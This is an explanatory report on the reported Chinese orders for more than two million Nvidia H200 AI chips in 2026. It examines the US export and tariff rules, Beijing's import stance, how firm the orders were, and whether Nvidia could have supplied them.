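# Chinese orders for over two million Nvidia H200 chips in early 2026

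## What is the H200, and why could Chinese companies order it?

The H200 is a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia has sold since 2024 for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. Until December 2025, US export rules almost entirely blocked its sale to China. On 8 December, President Donald Trump announced that he would allow sales in return for a payment to the US government. On 31 December, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. By mid-January, the United States had limited how many could be sold to China, and China was reportedly drafting its own limit.

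### The chip

A chip's usefulness for AI depends largely on how many calculations it completes per second and how fast data moves between the chip and its memory. Chris McGuire explains in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, that training a model requires both to be high, while inference (running a finished model to answer queries) often depends more on memory.

The H200's strong point is its memory. Nvidia's product page lists 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast memory stacked inside the chip package, a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, and a power draw of up to 700 watts for the chip. The H200 has nearly double the memory and 1.4 times the bandwidth of the H100, the earlier chip in the same "Hopper" generation. Both chips use the same processor, or logic die, but the H200 surrounds it with six stacks of newer memory while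 the H100 has five, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP).

Two figures circulate for the H200's computing speed, and one is twice the other. Nvidia's page gives 3,958 teraFLOPS (trillions of calculations per second) in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero in models that engineers have pruned to suit it. Lenovo Press, which publishes the server maker Lenovo's product guides, lists both that figure and the speed without sparsity, 1,979 teraFLOPS. Analysts of export controls generally use the lower figure.

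On that basis the H200 is about 6.7 times as fast as the H20, the weaker Hopper chip that Nvidia made for China, which IFP rates at 296 teraFLOPS. (IFP's summary gives "almost 6x", and McGuire says "over six times".) Nvidia had cut the H20's computing speed to fit under US limits, but IFP notes that the chip was still good value for some inference work.

Blackwell is the generation after Hopper. Its main chips in late 2025 were the B200 and the B300, and IFP compares them with the H200 in servers of eight chips each:

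| Eight-chip server | FP8 speed (petaFLOPS) | FP4 speed (petaFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Maximum power (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 16 | not supported | 38.4 | 10.2 |
| B200 | 36 | 72 | 64 | 14.3 |
| B300 | 36 | 108 | 64 | 15.1 |

A petaFLOPS is a thousand teraFLOPS. FP4 is a still coarser four-bit format, which few developers used for training at the time. Excluding FP4, a Blackwell server can do a little over twice as much computation per second as an H200 server, and the H200 server draws about 60 percent more power for the same amount of FP8 computation.

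The H200 was a generation behind when Chinese companies ordered it, but it was still in heavy use. IFP counted 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters in December 2025 as running mainly on Hopper chips. Chinese buyers also had no domestic chip as good. According to IFP, the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than the Ascend 910C, the best chip from the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei's published plans included no chip that would match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. IFP and McGuire both argued against selling the H200 to China, which matters more for their forecasts than for these hardware comparisons, since the comparisons rest mostly on published specifications.

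### US controls from 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, restricted sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips. BIS restricted those in late 2023, and Nvidia brought out the H20. In the spring of 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 too, but it reversed itself in August, when BIS approved H20 sales on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Chinese regulators had raised security concerns about the H20, and in September the Chinese government banned its firms from buying Nvidia products, according to *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), a commentary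 from ITIF, a Washington technology-policy institute. Throughout this period BIS treated the H200 more strictly than the H20, reviewing applications under a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers describe as an effective ban.

### The announcement of 8 December 2025

Trump made the announcement on his social media platform, Truth Social. He wrote that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers" in China and other countries, and that "25% will be paid to the United States of America", according to DW. He also said he had informed President Xi Jinping, who had "responded positively".

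Trump's post gave no number of chips and did not spell out the conditions, according to a Reuters dispatch that ran in Hong Kong as The Standard's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China Trump says*. He did say that the same approach would apply to other American chipmakers such as AMD and Intel, and that Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, were not part of the deal. Nvidia said the Commerce Department would vet the customers. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials saw the H200 as a compromise between sending Blackwell chips, which Trump had declined to do, and sending no American chips, which the officials believed would help Huawei sell its own.

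The announcement did not itself allow any shipments. The Commerce Department was still working out the details, and five weeks passed before BIS issued a rule that gave Nvidia a realistic chance of getting licences. Reports of the orders appeared during those five weeks.

### How the United States collects the 25 percent

Trump described the payment as a share of sales. In legal form it is an import tariff, even though the chips are bound for China. A White House official outlined the route to Reuters on the day of the announcement, and two documents put it into effect in January 2026. One was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the new licensing rule. The other was Trump's Proclamation 11002, the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative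 Products* (2026). Together they work like this:

1. The contract manufacturer TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia brings them into the United States. It has little prospect of shipping them straight from Taiwan to China, because the new rule eases licensing only for exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for H200s that go to China from anywhere else.
3. The importer pays a tariff of 25 percent of the chips' value on entry.
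4. An independent laboratory, with its headquarters in the United States and no stake in the deal, tests a sample of the shipment there to confirm that the chips match the licence application.
5. The chips leave for China under an export licence. The government keeps the money, since the proclamation rules out "drawback", a refund of duty that importers can often claim when goods leave the country again.

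The tariff applies to chips that fall within either of two bands of computing performance and memory bandwidth, according to the law firm White & Case's guide to the proclamation, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. Performance is measured as total processing performance (TPP), which US export rules calculate by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in the number format it uses. The H200's TPP is 1,979 times 8, or 15,832. The first band covers chips with a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and a memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second, and the H200 meets both criteria. The second band covers AMD's comparable chip, the MI325X.

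The proclamation exempts from the tariff imports for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer and industrial products and the public sector. White & Case concluded that the tariff was unlikely to affect chips that were not re-exported. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes the result as effectively a 25 percent export fee.

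Several lawyers and analysts think the detour has a legal purpose. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging a fee in connection with an export licence application. An import tariff is, on its face, neither, but whether a court would agree is unsettled. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) sets out both sides. Defenders of the arrangement can point out that the tariff might reach some chips imported for domestic use, and that H200s made in the United States and sold to China would not be subject to it. Critics can answer that the chips would probably never enter the country if the licensing rule did not require testing there, so the duty falls on them because they are going to be exported. The breadth of the exemptions seems to favour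 the critics. But it is hard to see who would bring the case. Nvidia has the most direct interest, and if it won, the government could refuse the licences. Two Nvidia shareholders did sue in a Delaware court in January 2026, but they sought company records, not an end to the arrangement.

### Two permissions for every delivery

Even with the tariff paid, a delivery to mainland China needs an export licence, which is US government permission to send a controlled chip to a named buyer. It also needs import approval, which is Beijing's permission for a company to bring H200s into the country.

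For the export licence, the January rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. To qualify, the exporter has to certify among other things that:

- the sale will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them;
- the chips will not go to military users;
- the Chinese recipient screens anyone who uses the chips remotely;
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will stay at or below half of its shipments for use in the United States (the US volume cap).

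BIS reviews applications that meet these conditions but can still refuse them. Transport Topics' *Trump Backs Nvidia Deal With China, Adds Chip Tariff* reported in January that licences might take weeks or months.

China's policy is harder to describe because Beijing gave informal instructions and published no rule. According to CNAS, Chinese customs authorities had reportedly told agents in January that H200s could not enter the country, while officials told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary" and discussed exceptions for universities and for research and development. The law firm Covington (2026) similarly reported that the government would approve imports only in specific cases, such as academic research. Both accounts were second-hand. Covington added that if the policy lasted, Chinese regulators might block many of the exports that BIS licensed.

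Beijing had already stopped purchases of the H20 a month after Washington approved sales in August 2025. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, told Reuters on the day of Trump's announcement, "Washington may approve the chips, but Beijing still has to let them in."

Neither permission had to be in hand before a company could place an order. Export licences and import approvals govern the movement of chips across a border, so a Chinese company could ask Nvidia for H200s in December 2025 and leave both for later. Companies that did so were ordering before either government's limit on quantity was public:

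- **31 December 2025:** Reuters reported the orders for more than two million H200s.
- **13 January 2026:** BIS issued its rule, including the US volume cap, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced. The rule took effect on 15 January.
- **15 January 2026:** Nikkei Asia reported that Beijing was drafting a limit on how many foreign AI chips Chinese companies could buy (the Beijing purchase cap).

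## What did the report of two million orders say, and how firm were they?

The figure of two million comes from a single Reuters report of 31 December 2025, which BNN Bloomberg published as *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025). Reuters spoke to five people, who all asked for anonymity because the talks were private. Two said Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. A third said Nvidia had asked TSMC to make more and that work would probably start in the second quarter.

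Two of the people also said that most of the orders came from major Chinese internet companies. Reuters did not say which companies, how many chips each wanted, what they had signed, or where its sources worked. The sources knew both the total demand and the size of Nvidia's stock, which suggests that their information came from Nvidia's side of the talks or close to it. Someone in that position would know the total better than any one customer, but might have a reason to make demand look strong.

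Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the number. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company continuously manages its supply chain and that licensed sales to China would not affect its ability to supply American customers. TSMC declined to comment, and China's industry ministry did not immediately reply.

On 16 January the Financial Times gave a lower total, reporting that Nvidia had expected more than one million orders from Chinese clients, according to a Reuters summary in The Sunday Guardian's *Nvidia H200 chip parts suppliers halt output after China blocks shipments* (2026). The two newsrooms' sources probably had different numbers in mind or were counting different things. Although "more than one million" does not strictly contradict "more than two million", a person who believed the higher figure would be unlikely to give the lower one.

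### What two million chips would have cost

Reuters' sources said Nvidia had decided to charge Chinese customers about $27,000 per chip. At that price, two million chips would cost $54 billion, a figure SiliconANGLE (2025) published on the day of the Reuters report. That is about a quarter of Nvidia's total revenue for the fiscal year that ended on 25 January 2026, which was $215.9 billion according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual filing. A 25 percent tariff on $54 billion would have brought the US government $13.5 billion.

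The $54 billion is a rough estimate. Two of the sources said the price was approximate and would vary with the customer and the size of the purchase, so the largest buyers may have expected to pay less. Reuters also did not say whether the price included the tariff.

Two weeks earlier, the semiconductor analysis firm TechInsights had put "unconstrained" Chinese demand at $40 billion to $50 billion in *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), which would be about 1.5 million to 1.9 million chips at $27,000 each. This gives the Reuters figure some support as a measure of what Chinese companies would have liked to buy, though TechInsights was estimating demand with unlimited supply, not counting orders. TechInsights was also careless on at least one point, crediting the H200 with 13 times the computing speed of the H20 by comparing the H200's speed with sparsity to the H20's speed without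 it.

### Figures for single companies

Some smaller figures reported in January 2026 were for individual buyers. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were each ready to order more than 200,000 H200s once Beijing approved, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). An order of 200,000 would cost about $5.4 billion. Together, the two companies' orders would make up roughly a fifth of the two million.

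ByteDance's budget implies a higher figure. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if China allowed H200 sales. Asianet Newsable converts that to $14.3 billion, which would pay for about 530,000 H200s if ByteDance bought nothing else from Nvidia.

Even three companies with budgets of that size would buy only about 1.6 million chips in total, so the company-level reports do not add up to two million on their own. For orders to reach two million, either the biggest companies must have wanted more than ByteDance's reported budget would cover, or the rest of the Chinese industry must have wanted several hundred thousand chips. Either is possible, since the Bloomberg figures are minimums and many smaller companies also train models.

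### Why companies wanted so many

The H200 was a good deal compared with the H20, which Chinese companies had been buying. Reuters' sources expected a module of eight H200s to cost around 1.5 million yuan, while one with eight H20s had sold for about 1.2 million. A buyer would pay 25 percent more for roughly six times the computing speed, making each calculation about 80 percent cheaper. The advantage is smaller for inference that depends mainly on memory.

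China had no domestic chip equal to the H200, which mattered most for training. Reuters reported that Chinese chipmakers had products that rivalled the H20, but The Standard's *ByteDance Alibaba keen to order Nvidia H200 chips after Trump green light* cited two people familiar with Nvidia's supply chain who said in early December that domestic chips suited inference better than training.

Chinese companies could already get H200s on the unofficial market, where Reuters' sources put the price of an eight-chip module at more than 1.75 million yuan. The official price was about 15 percent lower. The gap seems to have widened after Chinese customs officials began holding H200s at the border. Resellers then valued eight-chip servers at 50 percent above the official Chinese list price, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering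 sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. These are asking prices, and nobody reported how many servers were sold. Still, resellers would have trouble asking such a premium if few buyers wanted the chip.

ByteDance's plan also suggests that the interest was serious. Its reported budget for 2026 was about 18 percent above the roughly 85 billion yuan it spent on Nvidia chips in 2025. Because the H200 offered much more computing per yuan than the H20, that budget increase could buy a much larger increase in capacity. Companies also had a reason to buy early if they feared that either government might change its mind. According to The Decoder, Beijing wanted to keep companies from stockpiling H200s before it settled its import conditions.

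### What counts as an order

News reports used the word "orders" for several different things:

- An enquiry is a statement of interest or a forecast of what a company will need. It commits nobody.
- A purchase order is a formal request for a stated quantity at a stated price. Whether the buyer can cancel it depends on the terms.
- A prepaid order is one for which the buyer has already handed over the money.
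- A licensed order is one for which the US government has granted an export licence. The buyer may or may not have paid, and the chips still need import approval from Beijing.

A customer can pay before the licence arrives or long afterwards, so payment and licensing have no fixed order. Nvidia warns in the risk disclosures of its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) that customers may cancel or defer orders, and that publicly announced plans to buy its products are "often non-binding and may not result in committed volumes".

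In early December 2025 the Chinese companies were at the enquiry stage. Chinese regulators had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and asked them to assess how many H200s they needed, according to a report by The Information, relayed by The Standard. Days later, two sources told Reuters that Chinese orders already exceeded Nvidia's output of the chip, according to LexisNexis' *Nvidia considers increasing H200 chip output due to robust China demand*. Those orders may still have been small, because Nvidia was making very few H200s at the time.

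A Reuters report of 22 December makes it less likely that the two million were purchase orders. Nvidia had told Chinese clients that it would fill the first orders from stock, with 40,000 to 80,000 chips, and would open orders for new production capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid February*. Nine days later, Reuters reported orders for about 1.3 million more chips than Nvidia had in stock. Unless Nvidia changed its plans in between, it was not yet accepting orders for the capacity needed to make those extra chips.

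Nvidia's executives spoke of purchase orders as still to come. At the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas on 6 January, chief executive Jensen Huang said he did not expect a formal announcement from Beijing. "If the purchase orders come, it's because they're able to place purchase orders," he said, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO says purchase orders not formal declaration will signal Chinese approval*. Chief financial officer Colette Kress said the same day that Nvidia did not know when the US government would approve its licence applications. Huang called demand "very high" but declined to give volume targets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H200 demand in China is very high* (2026).

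The most direct evidence about the largest buyers came on 23 January, when Bloomberg reported that Chinese regulators had recently given Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance approval in principle to prepare purchases. According to the story, *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026), the three could now discuss specifics such as the amounts they would need. If that is right, the likely buyers of most of the two million chips had not settled their quantities with Beijing more than three weeks after Reuters reported the orders.

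Some companies may well have signed purchase orders in December. Reuters' sources used the word "orders", and Nvidia's approach to TSMC suggests that it took the demand seriously. But the timing of the other reports suggests that most of the two million were chips that customers had only told Nvidia they wanted.

### The dispute over payment

Reuters reported on 8 January that Nvidia was requiring full payment in advance for H200s, with no option to cancel, get a refund or change the configuration afterwards, citing two people briefed on the matter (The Daily Star, *Nvidia seeks full upfront payment for H200 chips in China*). If correct, these terms would make at least some of the orders much firmer. In special circumstances, a customer could offer commercial insurance or put up assets as collateral instead of paying cash. One of the two people said Nvidia had sometimes accepted a deposit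 from Chinese customers before, but was being stricter because nobody knew whether Beijing would let the chips in. The report also said Beijing had asked some companies to pause their orders.

Nvidia had reason to want such terms. After the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for chips and purchase commitments it could not use. Under the terms Reuters described, the Chinese customers would bear a similar loss on the H200.

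Nvidia disputed the report on 13 January. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company does not require upfront payment for H200s and "would never require customers to pay for products they do not receive", according to Business Recorder's *Nvidia says no upfront payment needed for its H200 chips* (2026). The same week, The Information reported that some Chinese server manufacturers had already placed non-refundable orders. Nvidia disputed that too, saying it does not take payment for undelivered orders, The Decoder reported.

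Part of the disagreement could be about wording. Nvidia might refuse refunds to customers that change their minds but return their money if the chips never arrive. Both the "no refunds" described by Reuters' sources and Nvidia's statement about products that customers do not receive would then be true. But this would not resolve the main disagreement, since Reuters' sources said that Nvidia demanded payment in advance and Nvidia said that it did not. Nvidia's statement carries considerable weight because the company was speaking on the record about its own contracts, but two newsrooms had separately heard of strict terms. No contract that would settle the question has become public.

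Nobody reported that customers had paid for two million chips. They would have had to pay Nvidia $54 billion before either government had approved a shipment, almost four times what ByteDance reportedly planned to spend on Nvidia chips in 2026. Nvidia reported no revenue from licensed H200 sales in its late February filing, but this does not rule out smaller prepayments, which companies normally count as revenue only when they deliver the goods.

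### Purchase orders and licences in February and March

The US government licensed the first orders in February 2026, allowing Nvidia to ship what the company called "small amounts" of H200s to specific customers in China. Nvidia said it did not know whether Beijing would allow any of them in.

A report in early March suggested that Nvidia was not counting on large orders soon. The Financial Times, citing two people, reported that the company had stopped producing H200s for China and moved the capacity at TSMC to its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin*. Nvidia did not immediately comment. Giving up that capacity would have been strange if Nvidia held binding orders for two million chips. It would make more sense if the orders were not binding, or if Nvidia thought Beijing would block delivery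 of even firm orders.

Less than two weeks later, on 17 March, Huang told reporters at Nvidia's GTC conference in California that the company had licences for many customers in China. "We have received purchase orders from many customers," he said, adding that Nvidia was restarting production, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026) reported that he called this "new news". In January he had said he was waiting to see the purchase orders, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang reveals chip sales in China* (2026).

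Huang's March statement is much better evidence that purchase orders existed than the December report is, because he made it publicly and under his own name. But he gave no quantity, and the "many customers" he mentioned could have ordered a few thousand chips each or a few hundred thousand. His statement is also consistent with most formal orders arriving after December.

### Why buyers order more than they expect to get

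When a product is scarce, a customer can sometimes get more of it by asking for more than it needs. Supply chain researchers call this shortage gaming. Suppose a seller has 100,000 chips and two customers who each need 100,000, and it fills orders in proportion to their size. If both customers ask for what they need, each gets 50,000. If one asks for 300,000, it gets 75,000 and the other gets 25,000. The second customer then has a reason to ask for 300,000 as well. If it does, each gets 50,000 again, but the seller now has orders for 600,000 chips, three times what the customers need.

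A customer can also place the same order with several server makers and keep whichever delivery comes first. The chipmaker may then count that demand two or three times.

Both tactics depend on orders being cheap to place and easy to drop. A company that has to pay $27,000 in advance for every chip, with no refund, risks paying for chips it doesn't need if it pads its order. Orders on those terms were therefore probably close to what the buyers needed, but it is disputed whether Nvidia demanded full payment in advance, and if it didn't, padding an order cost little. Reuters reported the terms eight days after it reported the two million figure, and it is not clear that they applied to the requests behind it.

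Chinese companies knew that Nvidia's stock was limited, which gives buyers a reason to order more than they need. But Beijing was considering requiring each buyer to also buy domestic chips in proportion to its H200s, which would have made over-ordering more expensive. No source described how Nvidia planned to divide the H200s among buyers, or said that any company had inflated its request.

### The RTX Pro 5500 orders of October 2026

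Some of the same buyers were named in a later report. On 20 October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500, a workstation graphics card that complies with US export rules. At about $11,400 each, the cards would cost more than $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's version of the story, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Two sources said orders from all Chinese customers had passed six million.

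Nvidia had told customers and partners that it could not guarantee it would fill the orders. One source said that partners might receive only 5 to 10 percent of what they ordered. Another said that Nvidia could make at most three million of the cards for the whole world in 2027, which would fill only half of the Chinese orders even if every card went to China. Nvidia expected to send early samples in December and begin commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*.

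This shows that China's biggest technology companies will order several times as many chips from Nvidia as it can deliver, and that people in the industry call these requests "orders" even when Nvidia has said it may fill only a small fraction of them. A report of two million H200 orders is therefore weak evidence that anyone expected two million H200s to arrive.

The low fill rate for the RTX card does not show that the H200 orders were padded. A low fill rate can come from a shortage of supply as easily as from inflated demand, and Reuters' sources did not say that the three companies had asked for more RTX cards than they could use. The 5 to 10 percent rate also does not apply to the H200, because Nvidia already had enough H200s in stock to fill about a third of the reported orders. The two products also differ in ways that affect ordering. The RTX card costs less than half as much, and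 the companies wanted it mainly for inference. They ordered it ten months later, when computing capacity was still scarce and they had less hope of getting anything better.

That last difference gives some reason to take the interest in the H200 seriously. In 2025 Chinese companies showed little interest in a similar Nvidia card, the RTX 6000D, because they hoped Washington would allow more powerful chips, according to Stan. In December 2025 the H200 was such a chip, so the companies probably wanted it in large numbers, whether or not they wanted two million.

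## How many H200s could Nvidia have supplied?

According to BNN Bloomberg, one of Reuters' sources said that around 100,000 of the roughly 700,000 chips Nvidia reportedly had in stock were GH200 "superchips" and the rest were standalone H200s. The GH200 combines a Hopper chip with one of Nvidia's general-purpose Grace processors. Nvidia planned to offer both GH200s and H200s to Chinese customers.

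That stock would have covered 35 percent of the two million chips ordered, or 30 percent if customers wanted only standalone chips. TSMC would have had to make at least 1.3 million more. CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s to all its customers by the end of 2025. This rough estimate assumes that a little under half of all the Hopper chips sold were H200s. If it is about right, Chinese companies wanted as many H200s in one year as Nvidia had sold since the chip came out.

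### Was the stock really that large?

Nvidia has not confirmed the figure of 700,000, which is surprisingly high. Nine days earlier, Reuters had described the H200 as scarce because Nvidia was concentrating on newer chips. Hopper products brought in only about $2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. At $27,000 each, that is about 74,000 chips, so a stock of 700,000 would have lasted more than two years at that rate of sales. Reuters did not explain why the stock was so large. Nvidia might have built it up before its customers switched to Blackwell, or held chips back in the hope of selling them to China.

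A stock of 700,000 H200s is consistent with Nvidia's accounts. Its quarterly report for the period to July lists total inventories of $21.4 billion on 25 January 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). Companies normally value inventory at what it cost them, and Nvidia's costs are about a quarter of its revenue. If that ratio holds for the H200, each chip cost about $6,750 and 700,000 of them would account for $4.7 billion, a little over a fifth of the total. The accounts do not list the H200 separately, so this shows only that the number is possible. *600,000 Nvidia H200 chips stranded in Hong Kong* (Mark, 2026) cites Reuters for a later report of about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, but it is not clear that these were the same chips.

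### The first delivery

Reuters reported on 22 December that Nvidia had told Chinese clients it aimed to ship 5,000 to 10,000 eight-chip modules by the Lunar New Year holiday in mid-February. That makes 40,000 to 80,000 chips, or 6 to 11 percent of the stock. One of Reuters' sources stressed that the plan depended on government approval and that nothing was certain.

Reuters reported 40,000 to 80,000 chips as the size of a first shipment and gave no order total in that report. Some secondary accounts treat the figure as an early total for Chinese orders, which makes it look as though orders grew at least 25-fold in nine days.

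The sources did not say why the first shipment would be so small. One possible reason is that chips in stock still had to be mounted on circuit boards before they could go into servers. Catenaa's *China Blocks Nvidia H200 Supplier Shipments Halting Output* (2026) cites a January Financial Times report that Nvidia's parts suppliers had been working around the clock to prepare for shipping as early as March. Nvidia missed the February target. A US Commerce Department official said that month that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to Chinese customers, according to a Reuters dispatch by Shivani Tanna.

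### What Nvidia needed to make more

An H200 needs three things that were in short supply:

- **Processors.** TSMC makes the H200's processor on its 4-nanometre production process.
- **Advanced packaging.** The processor and its memory have to sit very close together, so TSMC mounts them side by side on a base that carries signals between them.
- **High-bandwidth memory.** At six stacks per H200, 1.3 million chips would need 7.8 million stacks.

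Nvidia's newer chips compete with the H200 for manufacturing capacity, packaging and memory. CNAS notes that Blackwell uses the same 4-nanometre process and packaging as the H200. Asia Times reports that both use HBM3e memory, while the next generation, Vera Rubin, was expected to use the newer HBM4.

CNAS collected suppliers' statements about the shortage. TSMC's chief executive had said capacity for its advanced processes was "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, which has roughly 60 percent of the HBM market, had sold all its output through 2026. Micron, another memory maker, had also sold all its output through 2026 and could meet only half to two-thirds of its main customers' demand.

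These statements are good evidence of a shortage, but they don't show how many H200s Nvidia could have made. TSMC's remark covered advanced processes in general, and customers may have been asking for more than they needed. SK Hynix says it has sold out, but Nvidia is one of its buyers and could put HBM3e it had already bought into H200s, leaving less for Blackwell. Nvidia could therefore probably have made many H200s if it had been willing to make fewer of its newer chips.

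### When new chips could have arrived

The work Nvidia had reportedly requested from TSMC was due to start in the second quarter of 2026, though two of Reuters' sources said it was unclear how many chips Nvidia would order. SiliconANGLE, summarising the Reuters story, put the start in the second half of the year, probably by mistake. It also wrote that the remaining 1.3 million chips were "set to ship later in 2026", which goes further than the Reuters text.

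Delivering over two million H200s in 2026 would have been very difficult. Making an advanced processor typically takes about three months, and packaging, testing and assembly might take two more. On those assumptions, chips TSMC started in early April would be ready in early September, and chips it started at the end of June would be ready in December. All of them would then have to go through the United States for inspection.

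Supply depends as much on the rate of production as on the starting date. If Nvidia sold two million H200s between April 2024 and the end of 2025, it averaged about 95,000 a month. Sales peaked around the end of 2024, so TSMC probably made them faster than that at times. The table shows how many H200s Nvidia could have supplied in 2026, including all 700,000 in stock, if TSMC made them at the average rate or at twice that rate.

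| Production starts | New chips ready from | Total at 95,000 a month | Total at 190,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | Early September | 1.1 million | 1.5 million |
| End of June | Early December | 0.8 million | 0.9 million |

To reach two million with an April start, TSMC would have had to finish 325,000 chips a month from September to December, more than three times the average rate, while also trying to meet demand for Blackwell and Rubin. A supply of roughly 0.8 million to 1.5 million seems more realistic, and the upper end would have required Nvidia to give the H200 high priority. The Financial Times' figure of more than one million expected orders falls within this range, perhaps because the newspaper's sources were describing what Nvidia thought it could deliver, though it may be a coincidence.

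### Stopping and restarting production

On 16 January the Financial Times reported that makers of H200 parts had paused work after Chinese customs officials blocked the chips. According to The Sunday Guardian, the newspaper cited two people with knowledge of the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The parts included printed circuit boards, according to Report's *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* (2026). Circuit boards go into finished modules, so the pause may have affected the assembly of chips Nvidia already had, and does not show that TSMC had stopped making new ones.

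The Financial Times reported on 5 March that Nvidia had moved TSMC capacity from making new H200s for China to making Vera Rubin chips. According to Asia Times, the newspaper said Nvidia did not want to stay in limbo between two governments while demand for its most advanced chips was strong. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

The timing is a little odd, because Reuters' source had not expected TSMC to start on the extra chips until April at the earliest. TSMC may have started early, or Nvidia may have given up capacity it had reserved but not yet used. Twelve days later, Jensen Huang told reporters that Nvidia was restarting production, according to Axios. His statement supports the report that some production had stopped, but he did not say how many chips Nvidia would make or whether TSMC had given back the capacity. If TSMC had to start again with new wafers, few of those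 chips could have been ready before late summer.

The restart was probably small. In August, Nvidia disclosed a $0.4 billion charge for H200 inventory and purchase obligations it no longer expected to need, "as the demand for H200 products diminished". It took the charge during the six months to 26 July. At a cost of $6,750 per chip, $0.4 billion would cover about 59,000 H200s, whereas 1.3 million would cost nearly $9 billion. The charge was less than a tenth of the $4.5 billion Nvidia wrote off on the H20 in 2025.

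If Nvidia had made firm commitments for anything like 1.3 million extra chips, it would probably have taken a larger charge. But the charge doesn't rule out such commitments, since Nvidia could have used the memory and factory capacity for other products at no loss. The charge is also small compared with the estimated $4.7 billion cost of the original stock. Nvidia may still have expected to sell most of those chips, in China or elsewhere, or the stock may have been smaller than Reuters' source believed.

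Nvidia's total inventories and supplier commitments grew much faster, but apparently for its newer chips, so they are a poor guide to H200 supply. Inventories rose to $31.6 billion by late July, which Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* attributes to preparations for Vera Rubin. Commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the same quarter, mainly for memory, and then to $390 billion by October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

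Nvidia's reported stock of H200s was enough to cover what it eventually sold to China. It reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales there in the quarter to 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In the previous quarter, such sales were below 1 percent of data-centre revenue, or less than $0.9 billion. At $27,000 per chip, sales over the two quarters amount to at most about 120,000 H200s, less than a fifth of the reported stock.

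### Would American customers have had to wait?

Nvidia told Reuters in December that licensed H200 sales to China would have "no impact on our ability to supply customers in the United States". In January, the new export rule required Nvidia to certify that such sales would not take factory capacity from American orders. CNAS called the condition "impossible to credibly meet" while suppliers were already overbooked.

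Nvidia's claim is fairly convincing for the chips in stock. TSMC had already made them, and CNAS itself says that American purchases of the H200 had levelled off because buyers preferred newer chips. Some American companies might still have bought the H200s at a lower price, because computing was scarce. In November 2025, Nvidia told investors that cloud companies were "sold out" and that Hopper chips already installed were in full use, according to AllMind's *Q3 2026 NVIDIA Corp Earnings Call*. But American companies could have bought the H200s before December 2025 too, and Nvidia still had hundreds of thousands left.

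The claim is much harder to accept for another 1.3 million chips. These would have used the same processes, packaging and memory as Blackwell, and Newsquawk's *NVIDIA (NVDA) confirms it was granted a US licence in February* noted that Nvidia's finance chief expected supplies of advanced chips to remain tight. If the Financial Times was right that Nvidia moved capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin in March, H200s for China had been taking up capacity that Nvidia could use for its newest product, which American companies were waiting to buy.

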